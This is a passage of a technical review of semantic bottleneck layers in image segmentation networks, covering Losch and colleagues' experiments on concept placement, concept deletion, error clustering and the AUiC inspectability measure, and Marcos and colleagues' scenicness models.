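| After block 1 | 128 | 74.4 | 95.5 |
| After block 2 | 256 | 74.7 | 95.5 |
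| After block 3 | 512 | 73.1 | 95.1 |
| After block 4 | 1,024 | 76.2 | 95.5 |
| After the pyramid | 4,096 | 72.8 | 94.7 |
| At the penultimate layer | 512 | 65.1 | 94.3 |

The network trained longer is the fairer baseline, because the bottleneck versions also received 10,000 additional steps when their downstream part was retrained. Compared with that baseline, adding the layer after block 4 left mIoU unchanged and lowered pixel accuracy by 0.1 points. Compared with the original PSPNet, mIoU was 2.3 points lower. The 2021 experiments support the first comparison. Losch and colleagues trained their own baseline, which reached 77.6% mIoU, and the version with the layer after block 4 reached 77.4%. With the layer after the pyramid, mIoU was 74.7%, so the later position again did worse.

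Block 4 may do best because its features have already passed through most of the residual network, and so are likely to respond to recognisable parts of objects, while a residual stage, the pyramid module and the final layers are still left to work out the classes. At the penultimate layer, little remains except the final classification, so the 70 scores have to separate the 19 classes almost by themselves. mIoU there was 11.1 points below the longer-trained baseline.

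The good results after blocks 1 and 2 are harder to reconcile with the concept names. Early layers of a vision network mostly respond to edges, colours and simple textures, and a weighted sum of 128 such features is unlikely to detect an eyebrow or a bicycle chain. Yet placing the layer after block 1 gave a higher mIoU than placing it after the pyramid. The 70 weighted sums probably preserved much of the information in the 128 channels, and the rest of the network then rebuilt its usual features from them. If so, high accuracy with a bottleneck is weak evidence that its channels match their names.

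### How many concepts, and which ones

Losch and colleagues next varied the number of concepts, keeping the layer after the pyramid. They started with all 377 parts and materials in Broden+ and removed those that seemed least useful for street scenes. They first removed concepts related to furniture and household appliances, then animals, and then very specific parts of people and vehicles.

| Concepts | Parts | Materials | mIoU | Pixel accuracy |
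|---|---|---|---|---|
| 377 | 351 | 26 | 76.4 | 95.7 |
| 162 | 144 | 18 | 76.0 | 95.7 |
| 70 | 59 | 11 | 72.8 | 94.3 |
| 36 | 30 | 6 | 65.1 | 93.3 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 26.0 | 82.1 |

The pixel accuracy for 70 concepts is 94.3% here but 94.7% in the comparison of positions, although the two entries have the same mIoU and seem to describe the same network. Losch and colleagues do not explain the difference.

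With 377 concepts, the network did slightly better than the longer-trained baseline. Losch and colleagues conclude that performance is fairly robust to the number of concepts, and for pixel accuracy this is true down to 36. However, between 70 and 36 concepts, mIoU drops by 7.7 points while pixel accuracy drops by only 1.0, so the loss was probably mostly in classes that cover few pixels, such as motorbikes. mIoU is therefore the more relevant measure for a network meant to recognise vulnerable road users.

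Losch and colleagues also compared relevant concepts with irrelevant ones, using five set sizes from 6 to 86. According to the 2021 account, they picked the relevant concepts by hand and drew the irrelevant ones at random from the rest of Broden+. The relevant concepts gave higher pixel accuracy in small sets, especially those with fewer than about 60 concepts, but the difference was negligible at 86. They suggest that a set that large is "over complete", meaning that it contains more concepts than the task requires.

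This result is a problem for a design whose interpretability depends on the choice of concepts. A part of a cow or a sofa does not help explain why a region is a road, but its detector still produces a number at every position, and that number may differ between road and pavement. With enough such numbers, the layers after the bottleneck can separate the classes without relying on what the concepts mean. This is a form of leakage, which *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) later demonstrated with randomly generated concepts.

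The comparison used only pixel accuracy, which can hide differences on rarer classes. Cutting the relevant concepts from 70 to 36 hardly affected pixel accuracy but greatly reduced mIoU. At 86 concepts, relevant concepts could likewise have kept an advantage on rarer classes with little effect on pixel accuracy. The experiment shows that relevance is not necessary for labelling most pixels correctly. It does not show whether relevance matters for small or rare objects.

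### Deleting the evidence for a class

To test whether the downstream part uses the concepts sensibly, Losch and colleagues deleted the evidence for a class. For buildings, they set every positive score on a building-related concept to zero and recomputed the output. If the network relies on those concepts to recognise buildings, it should then mislabel most building pixels.

Losch et al. first tried this on a single photograph. The network relabelled the building as "wall" when the layer was placed after block 4, and as "sky" when it was placed after the pyramid. Few other pixels changed. They then repeated the test for four classes on the whole validation set. The table gives each class's IoU in per cent.

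| Layer after | Concepts deleted | Building | Wall | Car | Truck | Motorbike | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 91.4 | 51.4 | 93.9 | 81.1 | 63.2 | 74.1 |
| Block 4 | Building | 0.0 | 2.8 | 93.2 | 67.5 | 58.2 | 70.4 |
| Block 4 | Car | 90.4 | 33.4 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 59.6 | 71.6 |
| Block 4 | Motorbike | 91.2 | 47.6 | 93.5 | 80.1 | 8.9 | 72.0 |
| Block 4 | Bicycle | 91.1 | 49.3 | 93.7 | 81.0 | 11.6 | 7.7 |
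| Pyramid | Building | 25.5 | 36.8 | 92.5 | 70.1 | 58.5 | 72.6 |
| Pyramid | Car | 90.3 | 48.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 | 56.4 | 73.5 |
| Pyramid | Motorbike | 90.8 | 50.3 | 93.2 | 70.9 | 22.4 | 73.0 |
| Pyramid | Bicycle | 90.9 | 49.2 | 93.1 | 71.2 | 32.8 | 39.1 |

In every case, the class whose concepts Losch et al. deleted lost the most IoU. At block 4, deleting the building concepts lowered the IoU for buildings from 91.4% to 0.0%, while the IoU for cars fell by less than a point.

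Deleting the car concepts at block 4 also lowered the result for trucks to 5.6%. Trucks have only two parts of their own on the list, wheel and windscreen, compared with nine for cars, so the network probably learned to recognise trucks largely from car parts. Deleting the bicycle concepts ruined the results for motorbikes, but deleting the motorbike concepts had little effect on bicycles. Losch and colleagues attribute such overlaps to shared features like wheels and handlebars. If a developer "corrects" a high "car door" score on a truck, the network may therefore no longer output "truck".

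The table has only one baseline row for two networks, and it seems to belong to the network with the layer after block 4. In the pyramid network, the truck score was about 71% whether Losch and colleagues deleted the building, motorbike or bicycle concepts. This suggests that the score before any deletion was also about 71% in that network, not 81.1%. Deleting the car concepts would then have lowered the truck score by about 43 points instead of 53.

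At the pyramid, buildings kept an IoU of 25.5% after the deletion. Losch and colleagues do not explain why or list the concepts they counted as related to each class. If they deleted only parts, materials such as brick and glass could still have provided evidence for a building. The test also left negative scores in place, and a strongly negative score for "crosswalk" or "cloud" could help rule out other classes.

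The results are good evidence that the downstream part depends on these channels, but they do not prove that the channels detect what their names say. For example, if the "window" and "roof" channels for buildings both responded to any part of a building, including a blank wall, deleting them would still make the network mislabel buildings. There is a hint of this problem in the 2021 experiments, where channels trained on "eye" and "ear" in another street-scene network best matched the whole head. However, the labels used for that check did not include eyes or ears, so "head" was the closest match available.

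The selectivity of the test is also partly automatic, because setting positive scores to zero changes nothing where the scores are already negative. If the motorbike channels are negative on building pixels, deleting motorbike evidence cannot directly affect those pixels, whatever the downstream part has learned. In addition, a building with all its positive building scores at exactly zero is an unusual input, so some of the errors may come from the unfamiliar combination of scores rather than from the missing concepts. A stricter control that deletes other channels that are strongly positive on buildings would help with both problems.

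Losch and colleagues suggest that people could also add evidence to see whether this corrects a wrong label, but their experiments only remove evidence. Adding it would have tested the more practical use of a bottleneck, since someone fixing an error needs the edit to produce the correct label, not just a different one.

### Grouping errors by their concept scores

Losch and colleagues also used the scores to look for recurring mistakes. They chose the network with the layer after the pyramid, where the classifier uses only a 3 × 3 block of positions for each decision. Neighbouring positions have similar scores, so they averaged the scores over the nine positions, which gave 70 numbers per sample. They drew samples from the validation images and the 20,000 roughly labelled ones, and left out borders and very small errors.

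Losch and colleagues grouped the samples with agglomerative clustering, which starts with each sample as its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters until only one is left, forming a tree. They chose each pair using Ward's rule, which picks the merger that least increases the spread within clusters. They then worked down from the top of the tree until each cluster had at most 150 samples and at least 90% of its samples had the same outcome, such as a person correctly labelled or a sign mislabelled as a person. To see which concept scores were unusual in a cluster of errors, they compared it with the nearest cluster of correctly labelled samples from the true class.

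One cluster contained 41 samples in which the network labelled construction beacons as people, when the correct class was "sign". The network was very confident, with a gap of over 90 percentage points between its two most probable classes. The "skin" score was more than four standard deviations above its average, and "foot" was also high. Losch and colleagues think the colour of the beacons probably caused the high "skin" score.

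This explanation is plausible and suggests a repair, such as training the "skin" detector on more orange plastic. But Losch and colleagues don't report testing it directly, which they could have done by setting "skin" to its average value and checking whether the label changed. The choice of concepts may also have contributed to the error. None of the 59 parts belongs to a traffic sign, so the only evidence the network had for the correct class was materials such as metal and plastic, which aren't specific to signs.

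Other errors had different causes. In one cluster, the network labeled people standing between cars as "car". It had clear evidence for a person, but the surrounding vehicles made the scores for car parts even higher. In another example, it labeled a person in a doorway as "building". The detectors for leg, torso and foot had failed although the person was clearly visible. The information might have been lost in an earlier layer, and Losch and colleagues suggest using bottlenecks at several layers to find out where. As in Bucher and colleagues' system, the readable layer helps a developer decide whether to improve the concept detectors or the part that uses their output.

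The clusters are less useful for finding general patterns than their number suggests:

| Class | Error samples | Error clusters | Average samples per cluster | Average images per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 36,326 | 1,105 | 31.9 | 1.3 |
| Car | 169,116 | 2,833 | 59.1 | 1.4 |
| Bicycle | 39,240 | 855 | 45.1 | 1.3 |

The average cluster covers about 1.3 images, so most clusters consist of neighbouring samples from a single photograph. The 41 beacon samples came from three images and the samples of people between cars came from nine, so these two clusters are more general than most. Losch and colleagues hoped such patterns would allow simple safeguards that prevent errors while the system is running. But a safeguard based on one beacon in one photograph would be of little use elsewhere, and a developer would have to search through thousands of clusters to find the few that appear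 in several images.

### Predicting which pixels are right

To judge which of the network's labels to trust, Losch and colleagues trained a small classifier for each class to estimate from the concept scores whether that class was present. They tried a linear version and one with a hidden layer of 350 units. Both used the same 3 × 3 block of positions as the network's own classifier and learned only from examples that the network had labelled correctly. When the network labels a pixel "car", the car classifier's estimate serves as the confidence in that label.

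This network labels about 95% of all pixels correctly. Its accuracy rises to 99% if only the 76.3% of pixels with the highest confidence are accepted. The rejected quarter therefore contains most of the errors, and about one in five of its labels is wrong.

The comparison method measured confidence as the difference between the two highest class probabilities, which the network already computes with softmax. It did not use the concepts directly. If the network gives "car" a probability of 0.90 and "truck" 0.06, the confidence is 0.84. Losch and colleagues describe their hidden-layer version as "only marginally worse" than this baseline, without giving a number for the difference. The 99% figure shows that the concept scores contain enough information to estimate confidence, but the readable layer gave no advantage over the baseline.

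Confidence estimates were more accurate for classes with related concepts on the list than for classes without them. This can help developers choose concepts, because a class with poor estimates may need a concept of its own.

### What the downstream part hides

Marcos et al. (2020), in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, object that this design connects the concepts to the output through a "highly non-linear decoder", which makes the connection difficult to study. When the bottleneck follows block 4, another residual stage turns its 70 scores into 2,048 unnamed channels, the same kind of distributed representation the network had before the bottleneck. The pyramid module increases these to 4,096 channels, from which the final layers predict the classes.

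As with Bucher and colleagues' text, a person can therefore read the evidence but not how the network combines it. In the bicycle example, the formula engine − pedals showed that changing "wheel" would have no effect. Here, the effect of raising "metal" at one position depends on the other 69 scores there and on scores at other positions. Because the pyramid module averages over the whole image, an edit in one corner can affect labels in the opposite one. A developer can make an edit and recompute the output, but the result may not hold for another photograph.

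The concept maps also contain far more than 70 scores per image. Losch and colleagues trained on images of 651 × 651 pixels. The layer after the pyramid has one position for every 8 × 8 pixels, which gives about 81 × 81 positions, or some 460,000 scores across the 70 concepts. People can read these scores far more easily as 70 maps. But the downstream part can also use the shape and arrangement of the regions in the maps, which no named concept describes. A long, low region of "metal" and "glass" may be evidence for a car even if every score for a car part is low.

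The confidence predictor partly gets around this by approximating the network's decisions with a much smaller classifier. But the version with a hidden layer combines 630 scores (9 positions × 70) in 350 hidden units, which is still too complex to read like a formula. Like other post-hoc interpretations, the predictor is also separate from the network, and it may be right for different reasons than the network is.

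Moving the bottleneck closer to the output leaves less computation after it. At the penultimate layer, a person might be able to follow most of what remains, but mIoU was also lowest there. Different concepts might reduce this drop in mIoU, since the 70 concepts include nothing specific to signs and only two parts for trucks. Losch and colleagues varied the concepts only at the pyramid, so their experiments do not show how much of the drop at the penultimate layer came from the choice of concepts and how much from the simplicity of the final step.

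## Losch et al. 2020 and 2021: bottlenecks without concept labels, and a measure of inspectability

The 2019 design depended on thousands of labelled pictures and a hand-picked list of 70 concepts, and nobody had measured how well a channel trained on "wheel" responds to wheels. Losch and colleagues worked on both problems in a 2020 conference paper and a longer 2021 journal article. They added the unsupervised semantic bottleneck (USB), which needs no concept labels, and called the 2019 kind a supervised semantic bottleneck (SSB). They also introduced the Area Under inspectability Curve (AUiC), a score for how closely the channels of a layer match labelled concepts.

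### A second network and new baselines

The journal article tests the bottlenecks in two networks, PSPNet and MS-OCRNet. Both use the same kind of residual network, but MS-OCRNet replaces PSPNet's pyramid with a module that describes each pixel partly by the object region around it. It also combines results from several image sizes. Losch and colleagues probably added MS-OCRNet for the journal version, since the conference paper's reference list does not include it.

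They write an ordinary network as a chain of L layers and insert the bottleneck f_SB after layer i:

f_L ∘ … ∘ f_{i+1} ∘ f_r ∘ f_SB ∘ f_i ∘ … ∘ f_1.

The bottleneck reduces the number of channels, and f_r restores it so that the next layer can use the output. For the SSB, Losch et al. adapted the first layer of the next stage instead of adding f_r, because an extra layer might have improved accuracy by itself. The SSB and the USB occupy the same place in the chain but differ in how f_SB learns and what it passes on.

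In 2019, Losch and colleagues started from a published PSPNet, but for the journal article they trained both baselines themselves on the 2,975 finely labelled Cityscapes training images. The table gives mIoU in per cent for the supervised layer with the same 70 concepts as before. Stages 3 and 4 have as many channels as blocks 3 and 4 in the 2019 experiments.

| Position of the SSB | Channels replaced | PSPNet | MS-OCRNet |
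|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | – | 77.6 | 79.6 |
| After stage 3 | 512 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| After stage 4 | 1,024 | 77.4 | 77.8 |
| After stage 5 | 2,048 | – | 77.3 |
| After the pyramid | 4,096 | 74.7 | – |

PSPNet lost only 0.2 points with a bottleneck after stage 4, while MS-OCRNet lost between 1.4 and 2.3 points depending on the bottleneck's position. Losch and colleagues describe this as recovering state-of-the-art performance, but the best published MS-OCRNet result, 85.1%, came from a much heavier training scheme that used additional street photographs and even the validation images. The experiments show that a bottleneck reduces performance only slightly in a good network with ordinary training, but they did not test its effect in the strongest one.

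The downstream part of the bottleneck versions also received 60 more passes of training. In 2019, longer training alone had lowered PSPNet's mIoU by 2.3 points. The journal article has no baseline with the extra training, so the bottleneck itself could reduce performance somewhat less or more than the table shows.

### One active channel per location

A USB begins with the same operation as an SSB, a weighted sum of the incoming channels at each position. It then applies softmax to the K resulting scores:

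f_USB(x) = softmax(Wx + b).

Losch and colleagues train W and b together with the downstream layers, using only the street-scene labels and no labels for what the K channels should represent. They push the probabilities towards a one-hot code, in which one channel is 1 and all the others are 0. They expect a channel to specialise if it has to describe a location alone. A USB can also have several parallel groups of channels, each with its own softmax. A "2 × 50" layer has two groups of 50 channels, so two channels are active at each location.

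A few active channels can be enough for this task. A 2 × 10 USB after the pyramid reached 75.4% mIoU with exactly two active channels per location, whereas softmax had cut the supervised layer in the same position from 74.7% to 43.0%. The USB's two groups of ten channels allow at most 100 different codes, while the supervised layer's 59 parts and 11 materials would allow 649 (59 × 11) even if only the strongest part and the strongest material remained active.

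The difference is probably that the USB can learn whichever distinctions the task needs, while the supervised detectors stayed fixed. The detectors' list has only one part for roads, "crosswalk", and none for pavements, so the part detected most strongly at an ordinary road pixel may be almost arbitrary.

To reach a one-hot code, Losch and colleagues tried two methods. One adds a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the average entropy of the probabilities,

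H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

Entropy is highest when all channels are equally probable and zero when one channel has all the probability. For two channels, it is 0.69 when each has a probability of 0.5, and 0.06 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. Losch et al. multiplied the entropy by 0.1 before adding it to the loss.

The other method divides the scores by a temperature T before applying softmax, and lowers T during training. For two channels with scores of 2 and 1, lowering T from 1 to 0.1 raises the first channel's probability from 0.73 to above 0.9999. As T approaches 0, softmax approaches argmax, which gives the channel with the largest score a 1 and the rest a 0.

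The article prints the temperature at training step t as

Tₜ = T₀ + (T₀ − T_τ)(1 − t/τ)^γ,

with T₀ = 1, T_τ = 0.01 and γ = 10, where τ is the number of steps over which the temperature falls. This cannot be right. At t = 0 the formula gives 1.99, and at t = τ it gives 1, so the temperature would never fall below that of ordinary softmax. The schedule that matches the description is

Tₜ = T_τ + (T₀ − T_τ)(1 − t/τ)^γ.

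The temperature starts at 1, falls to 0.36 a tenth of the way through and 0.011 halfway, and ends at 0.01. *Semantic Bottleneck Layers*, a four-page version of the work by Losch, Fritz and Schiele, describes in words a fall from 1 to 0.01. The formula appears unchanged in Losch's doctoral thesis, *Improving Trustworthiness of Deep Learning via Inspectable and Robust Representations* (2024). The formula is probably a misprint, because the experiments below would be hard to explain if the temperature had stayed at 1 or above.

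To test whether the channels had become one-hot, Losch and colleagues replaced softmax with argmax in the trained network. If the downstream layers use only the strongest channel, this should barely change the output. The table shows PSPNet's mIoU before and after the replacement.

| Position | Groups × channels | Entropy: softmax | Entropy: argmax | Temperature: softmax | Temperature: argmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
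| Stage 3 | 2 × 50 | 73.0 | 0.1 | 73.6 | 71.7 |
| Stage 3 | 4 × 50 | 74.0 | 36.7 | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| Stage 4 | 2 × 10 | 75.7 | 32.9 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| Stage 4 | 2 × 50 | 76.0 | 25.8 | 75.8 | 75.5 |

The two methods look equally good with softmax. When softmax was replaced, the 2 × 50 layer after stage 4 lost 0.3 points with falling temperature and 50.2 points with the entropy penalty.

A network can keep the entropy low and still use the weaker channels. In the example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the penalty is only about 0.006, and a large downstream weight can turn the difference between 0.01 and 0.02 into a useful signal. Argmax deletes that signal. Low temperature removes it during training, so the downstream layers learn to do without it. Losch and colleagues report only one strength of entropy penalty, and a stronger one might have worked better. Their test still shows that a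 layer can look nearly one-hot while much of the information is in its smallest values.

### About twenty channels for nineteen classes

Many channels in the trained USBs were not active on any validation image. The table gives the number that were active on at least one, along with the mIoU after argmax. "Late" means after the pyramid in PSPNet and after stage 5 in MS-OCRNet.

| Position | Groups × channels | PSPNet: active | PSPNet: mIoU | MS-OCRNet: active | MS-OCRNet: mIoU |
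|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | – | all | 77.6 | all | 79.6 |
| Stage 3 | 2 × 50 | 33 | 71.7 | 17 | 76.0 |
| Stage 3 | 4 × 50 | 60 | 73.3 | 48 | 77.4 |
| Stage 4 | 1 × 50 | 18 | 72.4 | 12 | 75.9 |
| Stage 4 | 2 × 10 | 16 | 75.0 | 11 | 77.5 |
| Stage 4 | 2 × 50 | 14 | 75.5 | 20 | 77.3 |
| Late | 1 × 50 | 40 | 77.5 | 23 | 77.2 |
| Late | 2 × 10 | 19 | 75.4 | 17 | 77.4 |
| Late | 2 × 50 | 31 | 75.6 | 23 | 78.0 |

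Losch and colleagues conclude that about 20 channels are enough to "fully retain" performance from stage 4 onwards, but this overstates their results. With 20 or fewer active channels, both networks lost at least 2 points, and the one PSPNet version that matched the baseline had 40. Still, it is remarkable that a network can replace 4,096 numbers per location with two choices out of ten and lose only 2.2 points.

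More groups help most in early layers. In a larger set of PSPNet experiments with smaller training batches, a single group of 50 channels after stage 3 reached 61.8%, while three groups of 20 reached 68.7%. Later in the network, about 50 channels in total came close to the baseline (76.2% in this set-up), regardless of how they were grouped. But extra groups bring back some of the distributed coding that the layer is supposed to remove, because a location's meaning then depends on a combination of channels.

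Cityscapes has 19 classes, so encoding the predicted class itself would take about 20 channels. Much of what the USB learned appears to be this encoding. In MS-OCRNet with the USB after stage 5, one channel responds to roads, another to buildings, and others to people, riders, and bicycles or motorcycles. In 2019, Losch and colleagues left whole objects off their concept list because they add little to inspect, but nothing prevents a USB from learning them.

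Even a one-hot layer does not show everything that the later layers use. The MS-OCRNet version with a single group after stage 4 had 12 active channels, so each location had one of 12 codes. If the later layers had assigned a class to each code separately, they could have output at most 12 of the 19 classes, and mIoU could not have exceeded 63% (12/19). The actual mIoU was 75.9%, so the later layers must have used the arrangement of codes across the image, as the 2019 network could do with its concept maps.

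### How AUiC scores a layer

AUiC needs images in which people have labeled each concept's pixels. For every channel and every concept, Losch and colleagues choose a threshold θ, mark all locations where the channel's value is above it, and compare the marked area with the labeled one.

Ordinary IoU is harsh on small concepts. Take an image of 100 pixels in which a concept covers 2, and a detector that marks one of them and one wrong pixel. The IoU is 1/3. If the concept covered 50 pixels and the detector again missed one and added one, the IoU would be 49/51, or 0.96. To reduce this difference, Losch and colleagues average the IoU of the concept with the IoU of everything outside it:

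mIoU = ½ (IoU of the concept + IoU of its complement).

For the small concept, the complement's IoU is 97/99, so the average is 0.66, while for the large one the average stays at 0.96. The correction roughly halves the disadvantage of small concepts. Losch et al. add up the overlaps and unions over all images before dividing, so false alarms in images without the concept also count.

With the correction, a detector that marks nothing has an IoU of 0 for the small concept and 0.98 for its complement, an average of 0.49. A score near 0.5 is therefore worthless for a small concept, and AUiC counts only what lies above 0.5.

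For each pair of channel and concept, the method tests different thresholds and keeps the one with the highest mIoU. It then names each channel after the concept with the best score. Several channels may share a name, but each channel has only one.

The last step combines the channels' best scores. If mₖ is the best score of channel k and K is the number of channels, then

AUiC = 2 ∫ (share of channels with mₖ ≥ ξ) dξ, for ξ from 0.5 to 1.

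Integrating over the cut-off ξ removes the need to choose a single value for a good match. Suppose a layer has two channels with best scores of 0.9 and 0.6. For cut-offs between 0.5 and 0.6, both channels pass, which contributes 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. Between 0.6 and 0.9, only one passes, which contributes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Above 0.9, neither passes. The sum is 0.25, and doubling it gives an AUiC of 0.5.

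If all scores are at least 0.5, the result is the average of 2(mₖ − 0.5), here the average of 0.8 and 0.2. Two channels that both score 0.75 would have the same AUiC. Because AUiC is an average, it rises when a layer loses its badly matched channels, even if the good ones do not change. This fits the aim of having fewer channels to read, but it favours small layers over ordinary ones with thousands of channels. AUiC also does not depend on how varied the detected concepts are, so a layer in which every channel detected roads could score very well.

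Losch and colleagues also define a stability score, which compares a channel's mIoU averaged over different thresholds with its mIoU at the best one. The score is close to 1 if the threshold hardly matters. USBs scored about 0.94, while SSBs scored between 0.05 and 0.10, at most slightly better than ordinary layers. The high score for USBs is almost automatic, since a channel that is always 0 or 1 marks the same area at any threshold in between.

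Low stability means that AUiC only partly describes an SSB. The score depends on the area above the best threshold, but the downstream layers also receive the values below it, and the damage done by softmax suggests that they use those values. In a USB, a channel passes on only its active area, so AUiC measures what the downstream layers receive.

### What changed from Network Dissection

AUiC builds on *Network Dissection*, which also tests how well each channel detects labelled concepts. It sets each channel's threshold so that the channel exceeds it at 0.5% of all locations in the dataset. It calls the channel a detector if its IoU with some concept is above 0.04, and then counts how many different concepts the layer detects.

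With an IoU cut-off of 0.04, a channel can pass when only about 4% of the combined area of its activation and the concept overlaps, so a layer in which every channel passes may still be hard to interpret. *Network Dissection* reports that other cut-offs give the same ranking of networks, which matters most when comparing them. AUiC is better suited to judging a single layer, because a score of 1 means a perfect match.

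The 0.5% rule also fails for a USB. If a channel is 1 at 10% of locations and 0 elsewhere, no threshold leaves exactly 0.5% above it, and a threshold of 1 excludes every location. In one PSPNet layer, the older method with its default settings found a concept for only 4 of 25 channels, while AUiC's method found one for 20. The formula in *Network Dissection* keeps values equal to the threshold, so some of this failure may depend on the implementation.

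Losch and colleagues use four channels from an SSB after the pyramid to illustrate the correction for small areas. The table lists the two best matches by each measure.

| Trained on | By IoU | By corrected mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Hair | torso 0.07, painted 0.06 | person 0.57, hair 0.55 |
| Lamp shade | painted 0.07, brown 0.06 | shade 0.58, lamp 0.53 |
| Foot | torso 0.07, black 0.05 | person 0.53, foot 0.53 |
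| Wood | brown 0.07, painted 0.07 | wood 0.53, floor 0.52 |

The names in the right column are clearly more sensible, but the correction cannot be the only reason. An average of 0.55 for "hair" requires an IoU of at least 0.10 for hair itself, since the complement's IoU cannot exceed 1. That is higher than the 0.07 for "torso", so hair should have come first by plain IoU too. The two columns must differ in something else, such as the thresholds.

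The older method has two kinds of evidence that AUiC lacks, the first of which is human ratings. *Network Dissection* showed raters 15 image regions that strongly activated a channel and asked whether the assigned name described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of a scene network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Losch and colleagues report no such check, so a higher AUiC shows better overlap with labels, but not that people understand the layer better or find errors faster.

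The other is a test of whether single channels mean anything. *Network Dissection* mixed 256 channels with a random rotation, which the next layer can undo, and the number of detected concepts fell by 80%. A later version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also concludes that single channels are more interpretable than one would expect if all directions were equal. Ordinary training therefore gives channels some individual meaning, and a bottleneck adds to it.

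### Which layers scored best

Losch and colleagues computed AUiC with three sets of labels. The first, the 19 Cityscapes classes, covers whole objects and surfaces. The second, Broden, has 729 concepts of many kinds, but mostly from scenes unlike streets. They therefore made a third set, Cityscapes-Parts, by labeling 40 kinds of part, such as wheels, roofs and road markings, in 100 Cityscapes images.

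With the Cityscapes classes, USBs did best by a wide margin. Their AUiC was nearly 0.6 after stage 4, compared with 0.05 for ordinary layers, and 0.6 in the late position, compared with 0.1. With Broden, SSBs did best, reaching as much as 0.2 in the late position, compared with under 0.05 for ordinary layers. SSBs scored higher than ordinary layers at every position and with every set of labels. After stage 3, they were the only kind that improved on the ordinary layer, and Losch and colleagues suggest that networks may need distributed representations at this early stage.

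An AUiC of 0.6 corresponds to an average best score of about 0.8, which requires an average IoU of at least 0.6 with the concept itself. An AUiC of 0.2 corresponds to a score of about 0.6, which is possible with an average IoU of only 0.2. So the typical USB channel followed its class closely, while the typical SSB channel matched a Broden concept rather loosely.

Each kind of bottleneck did best on the labels closest to its training. USBs learned from the Cityscapes classes because they trained on the final task, and SSBs learned from parts and materials in Broden+. The USB is "unsupervised" only in that it had no concept labels. Its high score comes mostly from detecting the output classes before the final layer.

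This may also explain why the versions of the work reach different conclusions. The abstract of the conference paper reports gains of up to four-fold and ranks SSBs as the most inspectable, while the journal article reports gains of up to six-fold and ranks USBs first. In the four-page version, Losch and colleagues had only 11 images with part labels. On these, SSBs improved from under 0.1 to over 0.3, but with the class labels they did not beat ordinary layers everywhere. The journal article added a network and far more part labels, but it doesn't explain what changed the ranking. The six-fold figure fits the late position, but after stage 4, a rise from 0.05 to nearly 0.6 would be almost twelve-fold.

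The USB scores also come from selected models. For each position, Losch and colleagues picked the version with the best balance of mIoU and AUiC, whereas the SSB always had the same 70 concepts. After stage 4 in PSPNet, they picked the 1 × 50 layer, the most readable at that position. Its mIoU was 72.4%, 5.2 points below the baseline and 5.0 points below the SSB. In the late position, the USBs they picked were as accurate as the SSBs or slightly better.

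Pictures of the channels are consistent with the scores. In MS-OCRNet, the SSB after stage 5 shows car wheels, bicycle wheels, car windows, legs and torsos as separate areas, while the USB shows clean outlines of whole cars, people and buildings. Checking whether the network found a pedestrian's legs therefore requires the SSB.

### A name given in advance or afterwards

A channel in an SSB has a name before training, while a channel in a USB gets one afterwards, from its best match among the available labels. The units of some later classifiers are also named only after they are learned. A name assigned before training can seem more trustworthy, because somebody chose it and supplied examples.

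A high AUiC for an SSB doesn't prove that its labels are right, because AUiC scores each channel on the concept it matches best, even if the channel was trained on a different one. In the AUiC experiments, the channel trained on "hair" matched "person" slightly better than "hair", although Broden has labels for both. In MS-OCRNet, the channel trained on "arm" best matched "torso" in Cityscapes-Parts, which also includes arms. Scoring each channel against the concept it was trained on would be a more direct check, but Losch and colleagues show this for only a few channels.

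A name given after training is at least based on evidence about the finished channel. But it is the best match among up to 729 concepts, each with its own best threshold, so some match will turn up by luck. Losch and colleagues do not describe choosing the names on one set of images and scoring them on another. Luck cannot explain the main result, because ordinary layers were searched over the same concepts and thresholds and scored only 0.05 to 0.1 with the class labels. Luck could still affect individual names, especially for rare parts in a set of 100 images.

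The match also depends on which concepts people have labelled. If a channel responds to grey surfaces at the bottom of a picture, the closest available name may be "road", and the overlap may be high because most such surfaces in Cityscapes are roads. The difference shows only in unusual pictures, such as one with a snow-covered road. A channel trained to detect roads could have learned the same shortcut, so the problem can arise whether a channel's name comes from training or from matching afterwards.

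*Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (2022) divides a representation into a fixed number of groups and tests how well labelled concepts predict which group an image belongs to. This could reveal that a group corresponds to a combination of concepts, whereas AUiC would pick only one. The test would suit a USB because a USB already assigns every location to a small number of codes.

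None of these scores measures how the downstream part uses a channel. The 2019 deletion experiments tested this, but only for the supervised layer. Losch's thesis also applies its interventions and error analysis only to SSBs. In a USB, one could switch a region from the "person" channel to the "road" channel and check whether the region's labels change to match. If they did so across many images, and other regions kept their labels, a name given after training would have better support than an untested name assigned in training.

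## Marcos et al. 2019 and 2020: scene attributes with a simple final step

In Losch et al.'s segmentation network, a person can interpret the 70 concept scores but not the non-linear layers that turn them into labels. *Semantically Interpretable Activation Maps* (Marcos, Lobry and Tuia, 2019) avoided such layers by computing the output as a weighted sum of scene attributes. Marcos et al. (2020) replaced the sum with small groups of attributes that contribute to the output only when they occur together.

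Both models predict "scenicness", a score from 1 to 10 for how beautiful people find a landscape. The ratings come from ScenicOrNot, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs from across Great Britain that the public scored online. The attribute labels come from SUN Attributes, a separate collection of about 14,000 images, so no image needs both kinds of label. Because beauty is subjective, a user can't easily check a score of 7. Marcos and colleagues wanted to link the score to more objective properties such as "ocean" or "metal".

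### A weighted sum of attribute maps

The 2019 model uses 33 attributes that the researchers considered relevant to landscapes. Its upstream part, a 50-layer residual network called ResNet-50, produces one map for each attribute. During training on SUN Attributes, the model averages each map and converts the average to a probability with a sigmoid function. Training therefore only requires labels for whether an image has each attribute, not where the attribute appears.

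To compute the scenicness score, the model multiplies each map Aᵢ by a learned template Tᵢ and adds up the results:

zᵢ = Σₚ Tᵢ(p) Aᵢ(p) and y = b + Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ.

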